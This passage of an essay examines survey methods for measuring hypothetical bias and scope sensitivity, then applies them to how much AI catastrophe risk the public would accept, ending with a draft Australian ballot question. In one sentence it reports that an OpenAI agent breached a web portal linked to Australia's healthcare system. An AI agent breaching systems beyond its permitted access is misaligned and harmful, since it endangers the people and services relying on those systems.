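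The few trials that used real payments as a benchmark show partial success. In 2010, Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee tested the truth serum on more than one good, and it removed the bias for only one. A cheap-talk script did no better. In Menapace and Raffaelli's grocery experiment, the truth serum and asking for predictions about others each reduced the bias without eliminating it. Ray Weaver and Prelec found that the truth serum worked better than an oath.

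### Reminders, time and practice

The simplest remedy is to remind people that their budget is limited and that they could spend the money on something else. In two tests, from 1994 and 1995, such reminders did not remove the bias on their own, but Penn and Hu found that the reminders make cheap talk more effective. In choice experiments, researchers can also remind people that they are free to choose none of the options. Repeating this reminder before every choice eliminated or reduced the bias in a study of novel foods that included real purchases. In a study of forest protection, a single reminder had no additional effect when combined with a script.

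Health economists have tried to reduce the bias by giving respondents time to think. In 2007 Joseph Cook and colleagues let half of their respondents think overnight about a choice of vaccines. These respondents contradicted themselves less often and stated lower values, and later work found reductions of up to about 40%. But Elizabeth Tilley and colleagues compared people's answers with their later behavior in a study of cash payments to encourage better hygiene in Africa. Respondents with and without time to think had both named payments that were too low, and those given time were further off.

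Cummings and Osborne also tested whether practice reduces the bias. Groups voted hypothetically on one cause, then for real money on the same cause, and finally hypothetically on a different one. In the last vote, 22.4% supported the water guide, compared with 29.7% in a real vote, and 28.2% supported the Georgia land, compared with 25.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. People seem to have taken the last question more seriously because they had just paid or nearly paid. An AI survey could begin with a small real vote of this kind, though nobody has shown that what people learn from voting on a $10 donation carries over to a choice about survival.

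### How the remedies compare

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they bring answers closer to real choices.

| Remedy | Record against real choices | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty follow-up | Close match in several experiments | How researchers count answers | Needs a real choice to set the cut-off |
| Cheap-talk script | Many trials, mixed results | Wording | Pushes everyone the same way |
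| Oath | Good in auctions and donations, doubtful in choice experiments | Wording | Doesn't correct sincere mistakes |
| Practice with a real vote | Close match for two causes, one research team | Stakes of a practice question | Untested on unfamiliar risks |
| Bayesian truth serum | Partial success in few trials | Payment for the answer | Rewards sincerity, not accuracy |
| Inferred valuation | Partial success in few trials | Wording | People may misjudge others |
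| Reminders alone | Little effect, unless repeated | Wording | Assumes the cost is money |
| Time to think | Further from reality in one check | Time | Lower answers may not be better |

If a survey had no real choice to check answers against, certainty follow-ups would no longer rank first, because nobody could justify a particular cut-off. The truth serum would rank higher, because its scores depend only on respondents' answers.

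Haghani and colleagues conclude that the remedies mostly work, though none is a cure-all, and recommend using at least one in every choice experiment. This is good advice for surveys about paying for steak or clean water, where people usually overstate what they would pay. In surveys about accepting AI risk, the direction of the error is unknown, so a remedy that reliably lowers the answers is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it.

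Only the practice vote and the truth serum put real money at stake, and neither affects the policy in the question. Consequentiality scripts come closer, because they tell respondents that their answers may affect a decision. When Barrage and Lee tested one, the answers were statistically indistinguishable from real payments. In their tests, the cheap-talk script and the truth serum each worked for only one good. But researchers can use a consequentiality script honestly only if somebody with power over the decision has agreed to look at the results.

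## Consistency tests when no real choice exists

Researchers need a real vote or payment to tell whether most of these remedies worked. Where neither exists, they can still compare survey answers with one another. Suppose a woman says she would pay $20 to clean up one lake, and $15 to clean up that lake and a second one. Unless she wants the second lake to stay dirty, those answers can't both be right. Now suppose she says $20 for one lake and $30 for both, but would really pay $10 and $15. Her answers are consistent, but both are double what she would pay. Consistency tests can therefore show that answers don't all reflect one settled preference, but they can miss a bias that the answers share.

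### Birds in oil ponds

In a scope test, researchers check whether answers change when the size of the benefit or the risk changes. They usually describe different sizes to randomly assigned groups. If people offered a much larger benefit don't say they would pay more, the size made no difference to their answers. The NOAA panel wanted such a test in surveys meant for the courts.

The best-known failure of a consistency test concerns migratory birds that die in the south-western United States after mistaking ponds of waste oil for water. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to have the ponds covered. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. These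 averages are imprecise, because each group had about 285 people and answers ranged from nothing to $1,000 or more. Even so, the data rule out an average premium of much more than $37 for saving a hundred times as many birds.

Exxon paid for the study. Carson, who had worked for the government side in the Exxon Valdez case, objects in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that the questionnaire also told people what share of all the birds would die. The three versions gave this as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", which a respondent who cares whether the population survives could sensibly treat as the same. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss. But Carson's objection doesn't explain the answers of people who care about each bird, and 198,000 extra deaths should have mattered to some of the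 shoppers.

Carson had earlier found 30 split-sample tests in which people said they would pay more for a larger good. Two were large face-to-face surveys, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia, and in both, respondents valued the larger good at almost twice as much as the smaller. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, dispute the Los Angeles result. The smaller version would help two obscure kinds of fish, while the larger one added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People may have offered more because they like eagles, regardless of the number of species.

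### The Deepwater Horizon survey

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a team that included Carson ran a scope test for the US government. Interviewers visited 3,656 people at home, after the Department of Commerce had written to tell them that the study mattered for policy. Respondents voted on whether to pay a one-time tax, with the amount varied at random, for a programme to prevent the damage from another such spill. Some read a short list of damage covering oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others read a longer list that added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles. The table shows the percentage voting yes.

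| Tax | Short list of damage | Long list of damage |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2 | 57.7 |
| $65 | 43.5 | 48.8 |
| $135 | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| $265 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| $435 | 24.2 | 28.1 |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax it was higher for the long list. The votes also give a lower bound on what people would pay on average. For the long list, 28.1% would pay at least $435 and are counted as paying $435. Another 6.5% (34.6 minus 28.1) would pay $265 but not $435, and are counted as paying $265. Continuing down the column gives an average of about $152 per household, close to the published $153. The published figure for the short list is $136, which is $17 lower. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the expected direction about one time in 30.

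The minority who said yes at $435 account for $122 of the $152 long-list estimate. The two consistency tests can't show whether they meant it. If an extra 10% of every group had said yes without meaning it, support would still fall as the tax rose and would still be higher for the long list, but the average would be $43.50 too high (10% of $435).

### How much more is enough

A statistically significant difference shows only that people would pay something more for the larger good. In the Deepwater survey, respondents would pay 12% more to prevent the longer list of damage, but nobody knows how much more they should be willing to pay to prevent the harm to dolphins and corals.

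One way to express the size of the response is a scope elasticity, the percentage change in payment for each 1% change in the size of the good. An elasticity of 1 means that twice as much is worth twice as much, and 0 means that size makes no difference. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, report that some researchers accept anything reliably above zero, while others have proposed a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. Kahneman and colleagues list results from which one can calculate approximate elasticities:

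| Good | Increase in size | Increase in payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected in four western states | 57 times | 28% | 0.06 |
| Road injuries prevented in the UK | 3 times | 29% | 0.23 |
| Risk removed from chlorinated drinking water | 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |

A low elasticity can be sensible for wilderness, because the fiftieth protected area may matter much less to people than the first. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a study in which people valued the first five hectares of panda habitat at $0.72 each and further land at almost nothing by 200 hectares. Diminishing value was one of 13 explanations for insensitivity they found in the literature, and they tried several on their own survey about preventing oil spills in Arctic Norway. People would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to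 prevent a very large one, but the amounts for intermediate sizes did not differ reliably. The answers became more sensitive to size after they allowed for respondents' doubts that the programme would work. Such adjustments are reasonable, but with 13 explanations available, a failed test will rarely convince a survey's defenders that the survey is flawed.

Diminishing value is a much weaker explanation for insensitivity to scope when the good is a lower risk of death. For someone who maximises expected utility, removing a 2-in-1,000 risk is worth about twice as much as removing a 1-in-1,000 risk, so the elasticity should be close to 1 as long as the payment is small compared with their income. In the drinking-water study, people would pay $3.78 to remove a risk of 0.004 deaths a year per 1,000 people and $15.23 to remove a risk of 2.43. If each payment buys one year's protection, the first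 implies a value of $945,000 per life and the second about $6,300. At least one of those figures must be badly wrong. Carson himself names low-probability risks as one of the two main areas where surveys tend to fail scope tests, and says that diagrams can help.

### Whether the parts add up to the whole

In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) want a stricter standard than statistical significance. They prefer the adding-up test, which compares the value of a package with the values of its parts.

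Suppose a woman would pay at most $30 to clean up a lake. Once she has the clean lake and has paid for it, she would pay at most another $20 to clean up a river. Each payment leaves her exactly as well off as before, so the most she should pay for both at once is $50. If she says $35 for the package, she passes a scope test, because $35 is more than $30, but fails the adding-up test by $15. The river might be worth $28 to her without the clean lake, so the test uses its value to her after she has the lake.

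Desvousges and colleagues found that most published studies gave no way to judge whether the response to scope was large enough. They judged the scope effect in a survey by David Chapman's team to be real but too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that this criticism rested on a misreading of their survey. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, followed Carson and Groves's advice on drawing truthful answers and found that the values for the parts did not add up to the value for the whole.

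The economist John Whitehead reanalysed their data in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates in "An adding up test"*. He points out that the estimates depend on the statistical method, because support did not always fall as the price rose and many people still said yes at the highest prices. With three other methods, he found no significant difference between the whole and the sum of the parts in two cases. This is weak support for the survey, since noisy data make any difference harder to detect, but the noise also makes the original failure less certain. The dispute continued in Whitehead (2024), where he admitted one mistake, said that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged, and rejected 11 others that the other side had alleged.

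Carson thinks the adding-up test is too demanding, because respondents have to imagine that they already have the first good and have paid for it before they value the second. Ian Bateman and colleagues ran the test on students with coffee and pizza, which students buy often, and the students failed it too. This is a good defence of using surveys to predict behavior, since people who are inconsistent in real purchases should also be inconsistent in surveys. It is a weak defence of the idea that surveys measure settled values, because the students don't seem to have settled values even for coffee and pizza.

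### What a stated dollar figure expresses

Critics and defenders of contingent valuation explain these failures differently. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, blame an absence of preferences rather than poor survey technique. Their best evidence is the embedding effect, in which the value people give a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of something larger. In a study by Kemp and Maxwell, people asked only about preventing oil spills off Alaska said they would pay $85. When people instead named an amount for environmental protection in general and then divided it up, only 29 cents went to preventing those spills. If the answer can change almost 300-fold depending on how the question is asked, even a more careful questionnaire may only collect values that people make up in response to it.

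Almost two decades later, Hausman concluded in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that respondents often make up their answers on the spot, and that the method should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until its defenders solve its long-standing problems. Defenders, including Carson, say the alternative is to value wildlife at nothing. Hausman answers that Congress has to decide how much to protect either way, and can consider public concern without a dollar figure.

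Kahneman and colleagues think that respondents do have something definite to report, which they call an attitude, meaning how strongly a person likes or dislikes something. In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum considered some of 37 public problems. Some visitors said what they would pay for a solution, while others rated the problem's importance, their political support for a solution or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. All four measures produced much the same ranking of the problems. The rank correlation between payment and political support was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and each measure's correlation with itself was hardly any higher.

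The same thing happened when people set punitive damages against companies that had injured customers. The ranking of cases by dollar award closely matched the ranking by outrage. A juror's award isn't the price of something she wants to buy, so an attitude is the more natural explanation, and attitudes may explain payments for wildlife too. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that someone who reads about the oil ponds pictures one exhausted bird with oil in its feathers, and that her answer depends mostly on her feelings about that picture and little on the number of birds.

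Carson's best reply is that survey answers often match behavior. He and his co-authors compared survey estimates with values inferred from what people spent on travel, on houses in pleasant places or on protecting themselves. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey estimate averaged 0.89 times the value inferred from spending, which would be surprising if people were inventing their answers. But these comparisons are possible only for goods people use, such as fishing sites, so they are weaker evidence about goods people never encounter. Carson also found signs of publication bias, because the published ratios tended to be either close to one or very large.

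Carson's defence applies to surveys in which people vote on a specific plan and expect to pay for it. Few AI polls come close to that, and the attitude explanation seems the most plausible for the rest. Such polls can probably show whether the public worries more about AI than about asteroids. Estimating the most risk people would accept is much harder, because their answers have to change correctly with the size of both the risk and the reward.

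### Wording experiments on an AI pause

In March 2023 an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause of at least six months in some kinds of AI development. In April YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens whether they supported a six-month pause, randomly giving each person one of three wordings. The first only described the pause, and 57% supported it. The second mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% supported it. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits", and 60% supported it. Opposition ranged from 19% to 22%.

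This experiment tests sensitivity to arguments, not to scope, since all three versions proposed the same six-month pause. People with settled views would probably give stable answers, but with about 330 people per version, the poll could easily have missed a difference of five points. Oddly, mentioning enormous benefits didn't reduce support. People may have already thought of the benefits, or decided that six months was too short to lose many of them. They may also have reacted to the word "pause" and paid little attention to the rest.

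Support varied more between polls than between wordings. Earlier that month, the second wording had received 69% support in a larger YouGov poll with a different question before it. Later in April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a question that mentioned only "some" technology leaders on one side and "other technology leaders" on the other. It estimated 51% support, with 20% neutral. It warned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic could produce "pseudo-opinions", answers from people who have no real view.

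The second YouGov poll contains a clearer inconsistency. When asked about the end of the human race in general, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end it, and 46% that AI would. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. Naming a cause seems to have given people something to picture, as Kahneman and colleagues would expect. A question about accepting "catastrophe" could therefore get different answers if it mentioned an engineered virus.

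### Scope tests for accepted risk

Expected utility theory predicts how answers to the SARA questions should change with the numbers. A person who refuses a 1% risk must think the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. If she also refuses a 0.1% risk, she must think it more than 999 times as bad. That can be reasonable, since someone who counts all later generations might put the ratio in the millions. But in a large sample, some people's ratios should lie between 99 and 999, and those people should refuse 1% and accept 0.1%. So if half of one random group refuse the 1% risk, fewer than half of another should refuse the 0.1% risk.

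Support should fall as a delay gets longer, because people give up more. SARA's majorities for both ten and fifty years may be consistent with that, but comparing age groups is a sharper test. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for a 40-year-old, that respondents expect to live to 80, or to 100 with advanced AI, and care only about their own lives. People under 30 should accept either delay, those between 30 and 70 should accept ten years and refuse fifty, and those over 70 should refuse both. If support fell equally at every age, self-interest could not explain the answers.

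The longest delay a person would accept should be roughly proportional to the size of the risk reduction. Suppose a woman would wait at most ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and each year of waiting is equally bad for her. A cut from 5% to 4.5% is a ninth as large, so she should wait only a little over a year for it. If her answers had an elasticity of 0.2 with respect to the size of the reduction, like those for road injuries and drinking water, she would say about six and a half years.

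A respondent's answers should also add up. If she would wait six years to cut the risk from 5% to 2%, and another three to cut it from 2% to 0.5%, she should be willing to wait nine years to cut it from 5% to 0.5%. If she answers ten years to all three questions, she is probably expressing approval of caution, and her answers don't reliably show how long she would wait.

Another check is whether people multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its size, as in expected utility. Kahneman and Ritov found that when people judged a decline in an animal population, the effects of the species' appeal and the size of the decline added up instead of multiplying. The table shows what a person might pay to prevent four AI catastrophes if they multiply and if they add, assuming that killing everyone is ten times as bad as killing a tenth of humanity.

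| Catastrophe prevented | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance that a tenth of people die | $5 | $20 |
| 1% chance that a tenth of people die | $50 | $30 |
| 0.1% chance that everyone dies | $50 | $30 |
| 1% chance that everyone dies | $500 | $40 |

Both columns pass an ordinary scope test, because the payment rises with each increase in danger. Only the first could come from someone weighing expected losses. The second fits someone who thinks "that's unlikely, but it's terrible" and adjusts her answer a little for each.

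Answers that stay the same when the risk changes have at least two explanations. Some people may refuse on principle, believing that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives for a reward. Others may not register the difference between 1% and 0.1%, and respond only to the word "catastrophe". Asking about much smaller risks could help distinguish the two groups. Kahneman and colleagues note that even untrained respondents recognise 0.0004% as tiny because of the zeros. At that level, people who had missed the difference might start to accept the gamble, while those who object on principle would still refuse.

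People who refuse on principle may be sincere and might vote the same way in a real referendum, but their refusals don't reveal a maximum acceptable risk. Suppose 30 people in 100 refuse on principle and the other 70 would each accept up to 2%. Counting the refusals as zeros gives an average limit of 1.4%, though nobody in the sample has that limit.

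## Applying the methods to a question about AI catastrophe

Consistency tests can detect bad answers, but they can't fix the question that produced them. To vote truthfully on AI risk, respondents need to find the policy credible, believe it would affect the risk and expect to bear a cost. The survey also needs a rule for turning answers into a decision and somebody who might act on the result. The 2017 guidance by Johnston and colleagues covers each of these requirements, though they wrote it mainly for surveys about the environment and health.

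### A policy people can picture

Johnston and colleagues advise describing a policy that resembles a real action and could plausibly bring about the change the survey asks about. Some government limits on AI easily meet this standard. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models.

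A ten-year delay is a much bigger step. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises the closest proposal, a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules for it. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The pause has no fixed length, so a respondent who knows the bill still has to imagine a ten-year version.

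The question also has to specify what would stop. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some respondents may think today's chatbots already do, and so believe they are voting on whether to lose a tool they use every day.

"Catastrophe" needs a definition too. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts whose definition covered any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They rated 18 of 24 kinds of risk as more than 10% likely. A single hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so a respondent using that definition could accept a far higher risk than one thinking of extinction.

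### A cost that never arrives as a bill

A survey about a wetland can name a tax as the cost to respondents, but the cost of delaying AI consists of pay rises that don't happen and medicines that come late, which nobody is billed for. Suppose a household earns $100,000, and its income would grow by 3% a year with advanced AI and 2% without it. After ten years it would earn about $134,000 with AI or $122,000 without it. The delay would have cost it roughly $64,000 over the decade, but it might never notice the loss because its income would still have risen every year.

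Johnston and colleagues point out that many public policies cost people money through higher taxes, higher prices, lower wages or lower investment returns. Several studies have therefore used an unavoidable rise in the cost of living as the payment vehicle. Such a rise suits a delay better than an income tax, which only some people pay, or a sales tax, which people can reduce by buying less. Researchers could add up the losses from a delay and state the total as one yearly amount.

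That amount would still be small compared with the benefit. At the usual $10 million per life, cutting the risk of death from 5% to 0.5% is worth $450,000 to one person. Paying $3,000 a year for ten years would cost a fifteenth of that. A self-interested respondent who accepted the numbers would vote yes at almost any believable price, so her vote would reveal very little about the most she would pay. To make $30,000 a close call, researchers would have to offer a risk reduction of only 0.3 percentage points, and people are bad at telling such small risks apart.

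For many people, the larger sacrifice is probably the wait for the medicines. Its size varies so much with age and health that no single figure describes it. Researchers can at best state the expected gain in life expectancy and the length of the wait, and let respondents judge what these mean for them.

### A rule for counting the votes

Johnston and colleagues recommend a decision rule that is realistic and binding, and a referendum only where people would find one plausible. Australians should find one plausible, because in 2017 they took part in a non-binding postal vote on same-sex marriage, and parliament changed the law within a month of the result.

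Leaving out the decision rule may bias answers upward. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Taylor, Morrison and Boyle in which people stated higher values when the survey gave no clear rule. Two different explicit rules produced similar values. If the same holds for AI polls, which almost never state a rule, they overstate support for caution.

Researchers can't promise that a majority in their sample will settle national policy, but they can commit in advance to how they will report the result. They might agree to tell parliament that Australians support a delay at the stated cost if more than half of respondents vote for it, and that Australians do not support it otherwise.

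### One country's vote and a global risk

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that stopping the race to build superintelligence would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. An Australian who agrees should expect a purely national delay to achieve almost nothing. If she thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the rest of the world would follow Australia's example, the expected cut in risk is 0.225 percentage points instead of 4.5, and is worth $22,500 to her instead of $450,000. She might vote no even though she strongly favors a global delay, and the survey would count her as willing to accept the risk.

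One solution is to ask whether Australia should join an international agreement that starts only if every country with a leading AI company joins. If any of them refuses, the respondent pays nothing. Some fundraising schemes similarly return all donations if the total falls short of a target, and Johnston and colleagues report that this makes contributions a better guide to what people want.

The agreement must also take effect only if Australia joins. Otherwise, a respondent could vote no and still benefit from a safer world without sharing the cost. This condition is a little artificial because the leading developers are elsewhere, but Australia controls its own data centres. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), a parliamentary committee wants security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies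 train them in Australia.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 experts on how governments should set limits for AI, along with a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that reliable ways of estimating the risks are lacking, and one wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." A survey that stated a 5% risk as fact would therefore mislead people. It can instead ask them to suppose the risk is 5%, show it as a grid of 1,000 squares with 50 coloured in, and then ask what figure they had in mind.

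### What researchers may say about influence

Johnston and colleagues suggest making a survey consequential by telling respondents who is paying for it and how the researchers will share the results. They also warn against deception that could harm respondents or make the results unusable, and they consider it deceptive to let people think an option is under consideration when it isn't. So what researchers may tell respondents depends on what governments are considering at the time.

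In August 2026, Australia's parliament set up a bipartisan committee, which gave its early advice in October, after an OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to the healthcare system. The committee had delivered its final report by 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, so a new survey can't claim to inform that inquiry. But the early advice called for a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI. If parliament creates one, researchers could tell respondents that they will send it the survey results, and then do so.

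Researchers could tell respondents more about the government's own plans. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the proposed regulator would make companies report security incidents and allow independent evaluations of their models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the government has set no date for the legislation and wants the rules to build trust and attract investment. Researchers could truthfully say that the government is preparing an AI safety law and that they will send the results to the responsible minister, but not that the government is considering a ten-year delay.

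American researchers could tell respondents that a bill in Congress would pause advanced AI. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors unveiled it in September 2026. Unless it passes first, it will also lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so a statement about it could become false while a survey is still running.

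Officials might not give the results much weight. When Schuett and colleagues asked experts about nine ways of justifying risk thresholds, basing them on people's preferences drew the least agreement. The public also came last among six groups that might advise on thresholds.

In theory a small chance of influence is enough, so a modest, truthful statement about the survey's influence should do. But in the Quebec tree-planting votes, the people who thought their answers had only weak influence seemed to overstate their values. A better approach would be to persuade a minister, regulator or committee to promise in writing, before the survey starts, to publish a response. The questionnaire could then name that body.

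### A specimen question

The question below is for Australian adults. Each person would see one cost and one pair of risks, drawn at random from several.

> AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks. Such systems could bring faster growth and new medical treatments. They could also cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least one in ten people worldwide. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Please suppose that the chance is 50 in 1,000 by the year 2100 if nothing changes. Australia could join an international agreement to stop companies from building AI systems more capable than today's for ten years. Inspectors would check large data centres. The agreement would start only if Australia, the United States, China and every other country with a leading AI company joined. No such agreement exists at present. Please suppose that it would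 cut the chance of a catastrophe to 5 in 1,000. The AI tools you can use today would keep working. Treatments that need more advanced AI would arrive ten years later. Please suppose that these treatments would add five years to the average life. During the ten years, slower growth and the cost of inspections would leave your household with about $3,000 a year less to spend than it would otherwise have had, through lower pay, higher prices and higher taxes. You could not avoid this. Nobody knows the exact cost, so we are asking different people about different amounts. If the agreement did not start, you would lose nothing and the chance of a catastrophe would stay at 50 in 1,000. We will publish the results and send them to the federal minister responsible for AI and to every member of parliament. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator. It has not proposed a ten-year delay,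 and it does not have to follow the results. If more than half of the people we ask about this agreement at this cost vote for it, we will report that Australians support joining on these terms. Otherwise we will report that they do not. People do not always answer a survey the way they would vote in a binding ballot. Some support a proposal more in a survey, and others support it less. Please think about what your household would give up and what the agreement might prevent, and vote as you would in a binding ballot. Would you vote for or against Australia joining this agreement? How sure are you that you would vote this way in a binding ballot: definitely sure, probably sure or not sure? What chance is there that this survey will affect whether Australia supports a delay: none at all, very small, moderate or large? If the agreement started, how likely is it that your household would lose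 about $3,000 a year? How likely is it that you or your family would wait longer for new treatments? When you voted, what chance of a catastrophe did you have in mind with the agreement, and what chance without it?

### Testing the question and reading the answers

The passage before the vote is a cheap-talk script that doesn't say which way answers tend to be biased. Johnston and colleagues are wary of cheap-talk scripts because the scripts remind people that a choice is hypothetical and draw attention to its cost. This passage mentions the benefit as well as the cost, and it never calls the vote hypothetical. It may have no effect. Researchers could test whether it changes votes by leaving it out for a random half of the sample, though they still wouldn't know which half's votes were closer to those in a real ballot.

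Without a real vote to set a cut-off, the answers about certainty can only give a range. Suppose 62 of 100 people vote for the agreement and 38 against, and 20 of the supporters and 12 of the opponents are less than definitely sure. Support would be 42% if only the unsure supporters switched and 74% if only the unsure opponents did.

The survey offers "none at all" and "very small" as separate answers about influence because the theory treats no influence differently from even a very small one. Johnston and colleagues warn that excluding people based on these answers may make the sample less representative, so researchers should report the vote with and without them. The survey has separate questions about losing the money and going without the treatments because someone can expect to lose the money and still hope to get the treatments abroad.

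A vote against the agreement means that the respondent would rather accept an extra risk of 45 in 1,000 than the delay. To measure how much extra risk people accept, researchers could vary the size of the risk reduction. For example, one group could vote on a cut from 50 in 1,000 to 5, and another on a cut from 50 to 40. Comparing the two groups would also serve as a scope test.

This format treats safety as something people buy. Some would object that they have a right not to face the risk, and that AI companies should have to pay for their consent. Johnston and colleagues say that the choice between measuring willingness to pay and willingness to accept depends partly on who holds such rights. They add that questions about compensation are harder to make incentive compatible and lead more people to reject the scenario. This is a practical reason to start with the vote above.

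They recommend a rough minimum of four to six focus groups before a survey, and more for unfamiliar subjects, which surely include AI catastrophe. Participants could explain in their own words what would happen after a yes vote, which would quickly show whether they believed that China would join. The specimen asks respondents to suppose three things, and anyone who rejects one of them is voting on a different policy.

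The sample would also have to be large. Four costs and two cuts in risk make eight versions. A survey the size of SARA, with 933 people, would put about 117 in each, and chance alone could move each yes-share by nine points either way. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 3,000 people. Johnston and colleagues caution that volunteers from online panels are not a random sample of the public, even when quotas match the census, and that a telephone call is a poor way to explain anything this complicated. Good surveys of the general population often draw a random sample of addresses and invite people by post to answer online.

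### How much error the Australian results could survive

Nobody has asked Australians the specimen question, so researchers have to rely on the existing SARA answers. They can't measure the hypothetical bias in those answers, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to reverse each result. The table shows how much support would remain after correcting for different errors. A survey is "too cautious" if respondents would accept more risk in a real vote.

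| Error in the survey | Support for a ten-year delay | Share who would accept a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 3 points too cautious | 77% | 53% |
| 18 points too cautious | 62% | 68% |
| 30 points too cautious | 50% | 80% |
| 3 points too bold | 83% | 47% |
| 18 points too bold | 98% | 32% |

A majority would still favor a delay if the survey overstated support by less than 30 points. To erase that majority, three in eight of the people who said yes would have to vote no, with no opponents switching to yes. If a quarter of the opponents did switch, 44% of the supporters would have to vote no.

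An error of 30 points is large, but errors that size have happened. The gap was 18 points for the water guide in New Mexico, and support for the carbon tax was 20 points lower in Washington than elsewhere. The votes on football ticket stubs produced gaps of more than 50 points. Smaller errors can also add up. If the people who answered favored caution by 5 points more than the public, the lack of real stakes added 18 points, and a campaign against the delay took away another 10, support would fall to 47%.

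The answers on the 1% risk have no such margin. Even in a random sample of 933, chance could move a 50% result by about three points either way. Noetel says only that "half" would refuse, which could be a small majority on either side, rounded. The result is good evidence that the public is divided on the gamble, but it doesn't show which side would win a vote. The size of the majority for a fifty-year delay is unknown, so it could also be slim.

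Question wording can cause errors of this size even without any stakes. In February 2026, Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. In Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% did. Lowy offered two answers and nearly everyone picked one of them, which may account for much of the difference. The gap is again 18 points, which is enough to tip the result on the gamble either way but not enough to reverse the result on the delay.

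Public opinion also changes. The Lowy figure was 52% in 2024. SARA's answers date from 2025, before the breach of the healthcare portal, so even an unbiased survey from that year may not show how Australians would vote now.

### Substitutes for a real vote

Several real choices are close enough to AI risk that researchers might use them as benchmarks, and donations are the most obvious. Researchers could give each participant $50 and let her keep it or pass some of it to a group that works on AI safety. The money is real, but unlike a vote for a levy, her gift doesn't make anyone else pay. Suppose that $10 billion of research would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. At that rate, a $20 gift would cut the risk by two parts in 100 billion, which at $10 million per life is worth a fiftieth of a cent to the giver. If instead all 20 million adults had to pay $500 each, she would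 get a cut in risk worth $100,000 for her $500, so she could sensibly keep the $50 and vote for the levy.

Low turnout at protests about AI risk also doesn't show that the people who stayed at home would accept the risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, for reasons such as people's reluctance to think about death. People may also stay at home because one more person at a protest changes very little.

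Someone who pays extra for a safer AI product gets personal benefits, mostly privacy and reliability, that she couldn't get by free-riding on other buyers. A lower chance of catastrophe would benefit people who bought the cheaper product just as much. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,300 Australians in which privacy, jobs and misinformation were the top priorities for government action. A premium for a "safe" chatbot probably measures concerns like privacy.

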